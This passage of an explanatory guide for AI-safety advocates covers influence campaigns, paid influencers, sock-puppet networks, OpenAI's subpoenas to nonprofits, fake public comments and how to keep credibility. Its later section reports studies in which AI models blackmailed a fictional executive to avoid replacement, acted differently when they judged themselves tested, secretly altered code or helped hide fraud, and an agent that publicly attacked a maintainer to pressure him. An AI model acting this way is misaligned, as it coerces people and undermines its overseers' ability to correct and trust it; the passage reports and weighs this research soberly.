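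The claim that money produced the dislike is much weaker. Members of the public had their own reasons to worry, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Musk called the resignation a match, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses nearly the same image in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert thinks that events had made the public ready to react, while Musk thinks that campaigners had. Both could be partly right. To measure the campaigners' influence, a pollster would have to compare people who had seen the donors' films and advertisements with similar people who had not.

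### How much of it somebody planned

Parts of the launch were clearly planned. Lambert says Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert also suspects, without proof, that Coxon told safety groups in advance and asked them to share the thread. He calls this opportunistic coordination and says it is normal practice. He thinks nobody involved knew how far the message would spread.

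Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had little reason to protect Coxon, yet he judged Coxon sincere. Lambert's account would also explain most of what Thayer saw. People who worry about AI follow one another, so they would be the first to share a resignation like this even if nobody had asked them to. The date of the bill is weak evidence too. If Congress sees one notable AI bill a month, a resignation on a random day has about an even chance of falling within a week of one.

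The financial motive is also less clear than Thayer suggests. According to Ough, Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested to help steer Anthropic. Spreading a message that called Anthropic irresponsible would have been an odd way to raise its value. By the end of the month, Musk himself had endorsed finding ways to pace AI development.

Obsolete answers the charge of astroturfing by saying that no such campaign could collect 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the views were fake, but it doesn't address DEY, since a publicist can help start something that then spreads by itself. If Pirate Wires's sources are right, Coxon was less than frank about who was helping him. It would matter a good deal when the help began, because someone with a hundred interview requests may truthfully say he has no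 publicist and then hire one two days later. Even if he lied about his publicity, that wouldn't settle whether AI companies can control what they are building.

### The study of the backlash

Johnston asked the same question about the critics that they had asked about safety advocates. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected over 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety with the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Johnston thinks an essay by Amodei calling for slower development probably drew the attention to METR. Versions of all nine attacks had been around for a long time, but each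 became much more frequent straight after Coxon's resignation.

Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the industry or its political groups. Johnston names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". But Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

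Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted this message, so his study can describe who the loudest critics were but not what share of all critics had ties to the industry. It would miss someone who made the same argument in different words to two hundred followers. He also had no comparison group. A search for safety advocates would have found a jump on the same date and many accounts with shared funders.

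Timing is therefore weak evidence of coordination here. Thousands of people who had never met would have posted about Coxon that week, because that was when they heard of him. Other kinds of evidence are harder to explain without coordination.

| What several accounts have in common | How it could happen without an organiser |
|---|---|
| They post on the same day | They are reacting to the same news |
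| They make the same argument | It is an obvious one, or they read each other |
| They use the same sentences | They copied a popular post, which an investigator can look for |
| They repeat the same rare mistake | As above, but coincidence is now very unlikely |
| Their links pass through the same private tracking address | Hard to explain unless they use the same contractor |

In the chip-export case from January, the influencers began posting the day after Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so without the shared typing error, the timing would not have been evidence of coordination.

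Much of the September backlash was also in the open. When an investor posts under his own name that AI rules are a mistake, readers can see his interest and discount what he says. He may have agreed on the message with friends beforehand, as Coxon may have. The argument about liability law is a policy proposal, not an attack on anyone's motives, and the tester should answer it by saying, for instance, that a lawsuit comes after the damage and that a bankrupt company can't pay.

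### Paid influencers

Better evidence of payment came in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid, over more than a year, to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. It attributes at least two dozen paid campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose campaigns sometimes conflict with each other.

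The attribution to Urban Legend rests on the links that influencers shared. Their shortened links sent readers through mycreator.studio, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of these links also carried a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. In 2022, *WIRED* had identified another of the company's link addresses, and links from that address had also gone through mycreator.studio. Under an old copy of Urban Legend's terms, creators would receive fees for results such as clicks, and one influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links publicly invited her followers to sign up with the company. Urban Legend declined to comment.

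This is strong evidence that the influencers worked with Urban Legend and fairly strong evidence that they earned money from it, but much weaker evidence of who the clients were. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, which Model Republic links to Sacks, and several served Nvidia's interests, but a company can benefit from a campaign it didn't buy. The articles also took conflicting positions. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", which OpenAI's president is unlikely to have wanted, and three were cautious about AI or pro-safety.

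Some of the articles themselves look like paid advertising. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, published an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that piece within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who found the article through an influencer might have thought that the influencer and a journalist had independently reached the same opinion.

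Safety groups pay for attention too. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos about AI, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, has sponsored YouTube videos. Safety groups also spend heavily on elections. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a large YouTube audience, has said that somebody offered her money to promote AI doom. Her account, like Lorenz's report of the $5,000 offers for videos about China, is evidence that people made such offers, but not of how many other creators accepted. Whichever side paid, viewers can discount what they hear, as the tester did with the company's economist, only if the creator labels the sponsorship.

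### Fake accounts

The largest fake network in the debate took Nvidia's side. Model Republic identified more than 400 apparent sock puppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit that had posted thousands of times about the company since November 2025. The accounts opposed limits on chip exports, played down smuggling and attacked Anthropic's views on safety. Newspapers reported that American intelligence suspected someone close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of spying for China, which Huang disputes. Dozens of the accounts responded by defending him, and six pointed out in nearly the same words that he had already said Nvidia's newest chips were not going to China.

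The accounts posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. About 80% gave the United States as their location, but X warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those. The network also supports the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. American chip enthusiasts would be unlikely to share that interest, which suggests that the operator works for whoever pays. Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for the campaign, and an investor in the company or a firm that resells its chips would have had similar reasons to do so.

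On the opposite side, X has reported about 200 fake accounts that attacked data centres as part of a China-linked network. X can see login records that Johnston can't, so its attribution may be better than his. But nobody outside can check it, and X has the same owner as an AI developer that needs data centres. If the attribution is right, it shows that somebody in China thought the subject worth exploiting. Neither this network nor the Nvidia one is a reason to treat a farmer who objects to the data centre next door, or an economist who opposes export controls, as part of a covert campaign.

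Some apparent support has no sponsor. Johnston documented pornographic spam accounts boosting posts from groups connected with Leading the Future, according to Obsolete. Someone may have paid for this, but spam accounts also share popular posts to look like real people.

### Replying to the charge

Suppose a man in the thread asks the tester who is paying her. If she volunteers for a group with a large donor, she should say so immediately and then return to the bill: "Nobody pays me. I volunteer for a group that gets a third of its money from Coefficient Giving. The bill asks for outside tests before release. Which part of that do you think is wrong?" This takes her fifteen seconds, and he can't later present the funding as something she hid.

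Better still, she can answer before he asks by putting the sentence at the top of her page of prepared answers and disclosing there any help she gets from publicists. People react more to a connection that someone seems to have hidden than to the connection itself. The first reason Pirate Wires gave for its interest in DEY. was that Coxon had said he was working with nobody. If its sources are right, Coxon could have avoided most of that story by saying who booked his interviews.

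When the other side is the one being funded, she should answer its claim before she mentions the funding. An account that she suspects of belonging to the Nvidia network may write that export controls are useless because smugglers get round them. Plenty of sincere people think so too, and they will notice if she only calls the account a fake. She can say what she knows about smuggling and discuss the account's identity in a separate comment. She should address the identity first only when the claim depends on it, as when an account writes "as a nurse's aide, I can tell you that hospitals are dreading this bill".

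If she thinks she has found a campaign, she should publish what she saw and how she looked for it. Other people can check a claim like "I read sixty replies, and nine of them contain this sentence, which I can't find anywhere earlier", but not "The bots are out in force". She should also give the most likely innocent explanation, ask the people concerned for comment and print their reply. Model Republic mostly met this standard in its influencer investigation. It published its data and wrote that the influencers had "likely" received money, but its headline was a question about who paid them, which implies that somebody did.

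The hardest part is treating allies the same way. Brian Mast, the Republican congressman behind the chip-export bill, accused Nvidia's "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Many safety advocates favoured Mast's side, but at the time nobody had confirmed that Nvidia or anyone else had paid the influencers. Mast's side also had corporate support, since Microsoft endorsed his bill.

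A safety advocate can test herself by swapping the names. Thayer inferred a campaign from who shared Coxon's post and which donors they had in common, and Johnston inferred an industry push in much the same way, from who attacked Coxon's side and which companies they had ties to. If she finds Johnston convincing and Thayer paranoid, she should be able to point to evidence that Johnston has and Thayer lacks, such as a tracking link or an admission. There isn't much evidence of that kind for the September backlash itself.

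### What the campaigns achieved

Hardly anyone has measured what effect the fake accounts had. The Nvidia network most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former White House security official who argues for export controls. Dozens of accounts sent him more than 100 replies in total over about a year, or roughly two a week. That is a nuisance, but someone who posts often could easily miss it. The network may have had more effect by making legislators think that ordinary voters cared about chip exports, though nobody has shown that it did.

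The September backlash reached the White House, and Johnston thinks it is working in many ways, but he cites no polling showing that it lowered concern about AI. The polling he does cite measured the rise in attention after Coxon's thread. The thread was free to publish, whatever a publicist did to promote it, and it seems to have raised the subject's importance to the public more than a year of paid campaigns had.

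Election results are not much easier to interpret. Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June to Micah Lasher. Lawfare puts the AI-industry and AI-safety money in that race at more than $40 million, about twice Sledge's figure of $21.3 million. Sledge counted only Leading the Future and Public First, which may account for the difference. Leading the Future could claim a victory, and other legislators may well have concluded that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opponents. But both sides spent heavily, so we can't tell from the result what effect either side's money had by itself. By Lawfare's account, the money also turned a little-known state legislator's campaign into something of a national referendum on AI safety. An organisation that wanted to keep his law out of public view could have done better by spending less.

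In November the result went the other way. The AI Safety Newsletter (2026) described it as "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns on the issue, so its summary warrants the same skepticism as an industry group's. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) also judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but added that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

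Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, which probably explains much of the AI super PACs' record. Most of the Republicans they supported lost, but so did many Republicans they had ignored, and groups that had backed more Democrats looked effective whether or not their spending changed any votes. It is just as easy to give a super PAC too much credit when its candidates win. Suppose it backs ten candidates who would each have an 80% chance of winning without its help, and seven of them win. It can advertise a 70% success rate, although its candidates did slightly worse than expected. To judge the effect of the money, an analyst would have to compare each result with a forecast from before the advertising began, but most published tallies only count wins.

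## Coping with document demands and mass-produced comments

Subpoenas and public comments exist for good reasons, but both allow overload by procedure, in which someone sends a demand or submission that the recipient has to process whatever its merit. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and nobody can safely ignore one the way voters can ignore a super PAC's advertisements. The law also requires American federal agencies to consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule.

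### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) countersued the next April, accusing him of a series of attacks that ended in a fake takeover bid. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that in August the judge refused to dismiss those claims. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was behind its other critics.

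*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that by October at least seven nonprofits had revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All seven had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Encode had also filed an amicus brief (advice to the court from an outsider) supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had not, according to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and had since campaigned alongside several of the groups.

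In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reprinted Page's analysis and all nine requests to Encode. Six concerned Musk, his associates, Meta, the Future of Life Institute or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further, asking for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates; every document about OpenAI's governance; and every document about SB 53, the California AI law that Encode was then helping to pass. LASST's subpoena reportedly asked about two other California bills, including SB 1047.

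Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was having dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with the papers. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project was travelling when a process server knocked at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but the company had asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

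### What the demands cost

Encode had three full-time employees. It found lawyers who would work for free, and Calvin told Field that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

Pro bono lawyers can't search a client's inbox on the client's behalf. Suppose Encode had 6,000 messages about SB 53 or OpenAI's governance, and each took a minute to check for confidential material. Checking them all to answer the one-sentence request would take one employee 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, while legislators were still negotiating the bill.

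The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Complying could also have exposed former employees who had spoken to the group in confidence for its report on OpenAI.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost the groups as much as answering them. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

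### OpenAI's explanation and Achiam's criticism

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas were a routine way to find out who was funding groups that had sided with Musk. He thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and Encode had not fully disclosed its donors. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested how to bring the bill into line with other standards. Calvin replied that one suggestion, to count companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements, might have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

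The question about Musk was reasonable for some recipients, such as the Future of Life Institute, to which he gave $10 million in 2015. The evidence of a link to him was thin for others. The Decoder reported that OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners had named the company after the street's former name. Kwon described The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed", but Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had publicly criticised Musk's AI company as worse than OpenAI.

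Kwon's point about negotiation doesn't explain why the starting position included SB 53. A request limited to Musk's involvement in the bill would have served the purpose he described. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this, but he suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* gives that explanation some support. It reports that in July 2025 the judge faulted OpenAI for raising too many defences against Musk, many of them apparently irrelevant, and said that Musk's side overreached too. Intimidation remains possible, but nothing published so far proves it, and the groups would have faced the same bills either way.

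Some of the sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with public information. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He blamed such misuse of power on many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is compatible with Lee's explanation.

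### What became of the demands

Encode told OpenAI that Musk did not fund it and that it would hand over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon later wrote that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that "discovery is now closed", meaning the period for gathering evidence had ended. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for.

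*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ruled in late August that OpenAI would have to wait to seek further evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it. The ruling didn't decide whether the nonprofits had to answer their subpoenas.

OpenAI completed its restructuring that October (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's claims after a jury found that he had sued too late (Bennett and Holmes, PBS). Musk's lawyers were soon preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). If the case continues, either side could try to reopen the search for evidence.

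### Objecting to a subpoena

If the tester's volunteer group receives a similar subpoena in a federal case, it should find a lawyer at once and delete nothing, because destroying evidence can turn a weak demand into a serious problem. The cheapest response is usually a written objection, which the group must send within 14 days, or sooner if the documents are due earlier. It then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. The sender would have to pay to seek that order and may decide, as OpenAI apparently did with Encode, that the documents aren't worth the expense.

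An objection is more convincing if the recipient also answers the fair part of the demand. Her group could state in writing that it has never taken money from Musk or spoken to him, and then object to the request for everything about the bill. If the sender only wanted to know about Musk, the statement would answer its question.

She can also ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. Under the rules, lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening outsiders, and judges can penalise those who don't, sometimes by making them pay the other side's fees. One good argument is that the sender could get the same documents from someone in the lawsuit. Meta made this argument when OpenAI asked it for records of Musk's bid, saying OpenAI should ask Musk and his company xAI first, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). Meta, which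 has many more lawyers than Encode has employees, also called the request "overly burdensome".

Another argument rests on the constitutional right to associate with others. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage see the internal strategy messages of the campaign for the ban. The same reasoning could protect Encode's internal discussions of SB 53. It would protect emails to legislators or former OpenAI employees less, because the court limited its ruling to messages among the people planning the campaign. Safety advocates seeking Build American AI's strategy memos would face the same obstacle.

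Many states have laws against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which are meant to silence speech by making it expensive. California's law lets someone sued over a public statement ask the court to throw out a weak claim early and make the other side pay the legal fees. These laws generally don't help a group like Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed but hadn't sued, because a subpoena to someone outside the lawsuit contains no claim for the court to throw out. Legislators could close the gap by making anyone who sends an advocacy group an unreasonable subpoena pay the cost of resisting it.

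### Going public

Publicizing a document demand costs almost nothing and can embarrass a company that cares about its reputation. Calvin's account drew criticism of OpenAI from its own staff and from Helen Toner, a former board member. It also led Kwon to publish the requests, which confirmed that OpenAI had asked for everything about SB 53.

Calvin had waited until the governor signed the bill, because he didn't want the debate to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. But because he waited, legislators voted without knowing the full extent of the demand. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had the same worry about the restructuring. She told Field that people "end up with a story about the subpoenas" and lose sight of what happens to a charity's assets.

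The attention can also hurt the target. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston traced his insurance trouble partly to the news coverage. The headline's wording carries another risk. The visitor was a process server delivering a demand for documents, so an OpenAI spokesman could spend an interview disputing the word "threats". If her lawyer agrees to publicity, the tester should publish the exact wording of the request and let readers judge it.

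### Fake comments on net neutrality

Large numbers of comments put officials in the same position as Encode. An American agency that proposes a rule usually has to invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that broadband companies had funded. Marketing firms hired to collect comments from the public had instead made them up and signed them with real people's names. James did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college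 student used software to submit another 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules, all under invented names.

So at most about one comment in five was genuine, and the totals reflected mainly which side had better software or a larger budget. Many of the fakes were easy to spot once someone looked, because they repeated the same text or recombined the same phrases, but a language model can write every comment differently.

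### The Los Angeles air-quality vote

More recently, in June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the comments had come through a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments in their names.

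Three denials are a reason to investigate, but they can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. A comment written by software still expresses a landlord's opinion if he reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it. We also can't tell from the vote whether the comments decided the matter, since some board members may have opposed the rules anyway. The staff were right to ask whether the named person had agreed to the message. Asking a few hundred randomly chosen senders would have given a usable estimate, provided enough of them replied.

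### Counting comments and grouping arguments

Suppose an agency proposes outside testing of AI models and 2,000 people comment, 1,200 in favour and 800 against, so 60% of the comments support the rule. Somebody then submits 10,000 machine-written comments against it, at a cent each. For $100, they have cut support among the comments to 10%. If officials report that figure to their board, they give the next campaign a reason to spend more.

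An agency can handle mass-produced comments by sorting them according to the argument they make. If 10,000 of them repeat an objection that 150 real people have already made, such as that testing would delay small firms, the agency still has only one argument to answer. Software can do most of the sorting, even when the wording varies, and officials can read a random sample from each group to catch mistakes. They should read the comments that fit no group most carefully, because these may include a rare objection from someone who knows the subject.

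Grouping similar comments makes it less useful to submit the same objection many times, but it doesn't stop someone from asking a model for 300 different objections. Officials would then face a Gish gallop and be legally required to respond to every significant point in it. Made-up personal experiences are even harder to handle, so officials should check who a commenter is before relying on her story.

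Grouping comments by argument can be unfair to real people. If 3,000 people each send a safety group's template letter, grouping reduces them to one argument. That is fair when the agency wants to know whether the rule has a flaw, because repeating an objection doesn't make it more valid. It is less fair when the agency wants to know how many people the rule would affect or how strongly they feel. People use templates because they have jobs, write poorly, or don't know what a regulation is supposed to look like, which doesn't make their agreement less sincere.

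For each argument, an agency can report how many comments contained it and how many people confirmed by email that they had sent one. An engineer at an AI company may not want to confirm if doing so would attach her name to a complaint about her employer, so agencies could let people like her confirm their identity privately. Even a perfect count covers only people who chose to write, so an agency that wants to know what the public thinks should commission a poll.

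A tester who sends officials a template letter should add two sentences that only she could write, such as how long it took her to find a serious fault in the last product she tested. This gives officials something new to consider. If her group has 3,000 supporters who agree on everything, it should send one letter with 3,000 signatures, which shows the same support and leaves officials only one letter to read.

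## Keeping credibility while replying

If a letter signed by 3,000 people contains one wrong figure, its opponents can quote that figure and ignore the rest. The same is true of a reply in a comment thread. Anton Leicht, the sceptic of mass movements quoted earlier, counts expert credibility among the AI safety community's strongest assets, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That credibility is easy to lose. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of his remark about burning down AI companies' labs. Sherman later said he regretted the wording. Most damage is smaller and starts when somebody exaggerates a true finding.

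### The 96% blackmail figure

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes a test of 16 AI models from several companies. Researchers put each model in charge of email at an invented firm and told it to serve American interests. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace the model with another one, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

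The researchers had ruled out alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any successor would share Johnson's views. They had also rewritten the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in real use, and that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have led the models to connect them.

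Much of this was lost in the coverage. The blackmail result first appeared in May 2025 in a 120-page safety report, and Fortune (2025) described headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". A month later, another Fortune article (2025) explained how artificial the test was, but called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate. It was the lowest only among the five models in the chart near the top of Anthropic's post. The chart of all 16, much further down, shows four at 15% or below, so Anthropic's choice of chart is partly to blame. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who profits from fear of AI, notes that the 96% was not faked but was repeated without its conditions. It makes the same complaint about how people cited Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. He put the risk of catastrophe within ten years above 10% but thought the risk from current models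 manageable, and each side repeated only the half that suited it.

Critics then used the missing conditions to dismiss the whole study. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes David Sacks, who called the study irresponsible. It also quotes Betsy Atkins, chair of an advisory board at Google Cloud, who had made the study sound worse than it was. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected to a documentary in which Jeffrey Ladish, a safety advocate, says the model learned to blackmail "on its own". The table compares these claims with what Anthropic reported.

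| Claim | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Atkins: every model "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter | The researchers had given the models access to the emails |
| Ladish: the model learned this "on its own" | Nobody told it to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had reworked the scenario until it usually did |
| Sacks: blackmail was "the only logical result" | Four of the 16 models rarely or never did it |
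| Sacks: the AI was following "a form of instruction" | When told not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 37% of runs |

Sacks was right that the researchers reworked their prompts many times. He put it at more than 200 attempts, and *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as saying they went through "hundreds of prompts". Lynch added that prompts developed on Claude also worked on other companies' models, which is harder to explain as a trick. Sacks could also have cited a remark that Willison (2026) reprints. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". This remark is a reason to check how Anthropic presented the result, but it doesn't change what the models did.

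A better objection is that the models recognised the scenario as fiction and acted out a role. The researchers examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only acting, but a model's stated reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour.

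*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that contrived tests are meant to show that a behaviour exists and what brings it out, not what a model usually does. It suggests measuring how long people need to bring the behaviour out, which would be more informative to the public than the 96% figure.

The software tester can be striking and correct in one sentence: "In a 2025 test that blocked its other options, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs, though nobody had told it to." The words "blocked its other options" take her a second to say and leave Sacks little to expose.

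### What later tests found

She should add that newer models do better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. The company found that training on examples of good behaviour helped more when the examples also explained the reasons for it.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports nearly perfect behaviour on an expanded version of the test, but leaves out the full results because the model's responses often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust it to behave the same way in a real emergency. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the original scenarios on several companies' models. The models refused to leak secrets, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while apparently heading for a refusal.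 The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, since the published ones no longer reveal much.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in models from six developers. In simulations, some models secretly altered code or helped a user hide a fraud. The researchers warn against ranking models by these results, because they ran each scenario only 20 times per model and had searched for scenarios that produced failures.

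They also mention a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him reverse the decision. Sacks had said that nobody had seen "this behavior in the wild". That may still be true of blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but it is no longer true of AI agents putting pressure on people.

### Admitting uncertainty

Advocates often leave out qualifications because they fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000).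 One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All three groups then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

| | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
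| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small fall in the second column could be chance. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague warning lowered it by 0.55. The range made almost no difference to trust in the source. The results were similar for immigration, whatever readers thought of immigrants. BBC readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% about equally with or without the words "between 3.7% and 4.1%". *Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, points out that people ought to be less confident in a figure once they know it is uncertain.

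Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 2,309 Britons an estimate of daily Covid deaths for either the past week or the coming one. Including a range did not reduce trust in either estimate or in the people who produced it, even though people may blame a forecaster for not knowing. In a larger experiment on hospital admissions, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 of a point out of seven, and a vague warning of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Stating uncertainty never raised trust, so advocates shouldn't expect people to trust them more for admitting doubt.

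These were mostly official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. An advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 50% may get a different reaction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the closest experiments on AI, but they measured how much headlines about extinction worried people, not whether people trusted the writers.

The tester should still give a range rather than a vague answer. If someone asks how long outside testing would delay a model, "two to six weeks, going by how long the companies' own tests take" is better than "nobody really knows". But she needs grounds for both ends of the range, because a made-up range overstates what she knows even if it sounds modest.

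### Forecasts that people can check

The claim "AI will soon be able to shut down a hospital" can't be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline and doesn't require a shutdown to ever happen. A forecast that people can check includes an event, a deadline, a probability and someone who will decide whether the event happened. For example, an advocate could write, "I think there's a 30% chance that by the end of 2029 a national cybersecurity agency will report that an AI agent, acting without orders, closed a hospital for a day."

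If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a hospital will close and it stays open, she wasn't necessarily wrong, since she thought closure unlikely. Judging her skill takes a series of forecasts. One common score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Her forecast would score 0.09 if the hospital stays open and 0.49 if it closes. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so the forecaster should average less than that over twenty or thirty forecasts.

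An advocate who forecasts extinction can name earlier signs that would change her mind, such as models hiding mistakes from their developers less often as they improve.

She should also expect to revise her estimate. Suppose her 30% covers three years and the risk is the same in each. If the first year passes without the event, the chance for the remaining two is about 21%. She can then lower her figure without backing down, because the old one included a year that is over.

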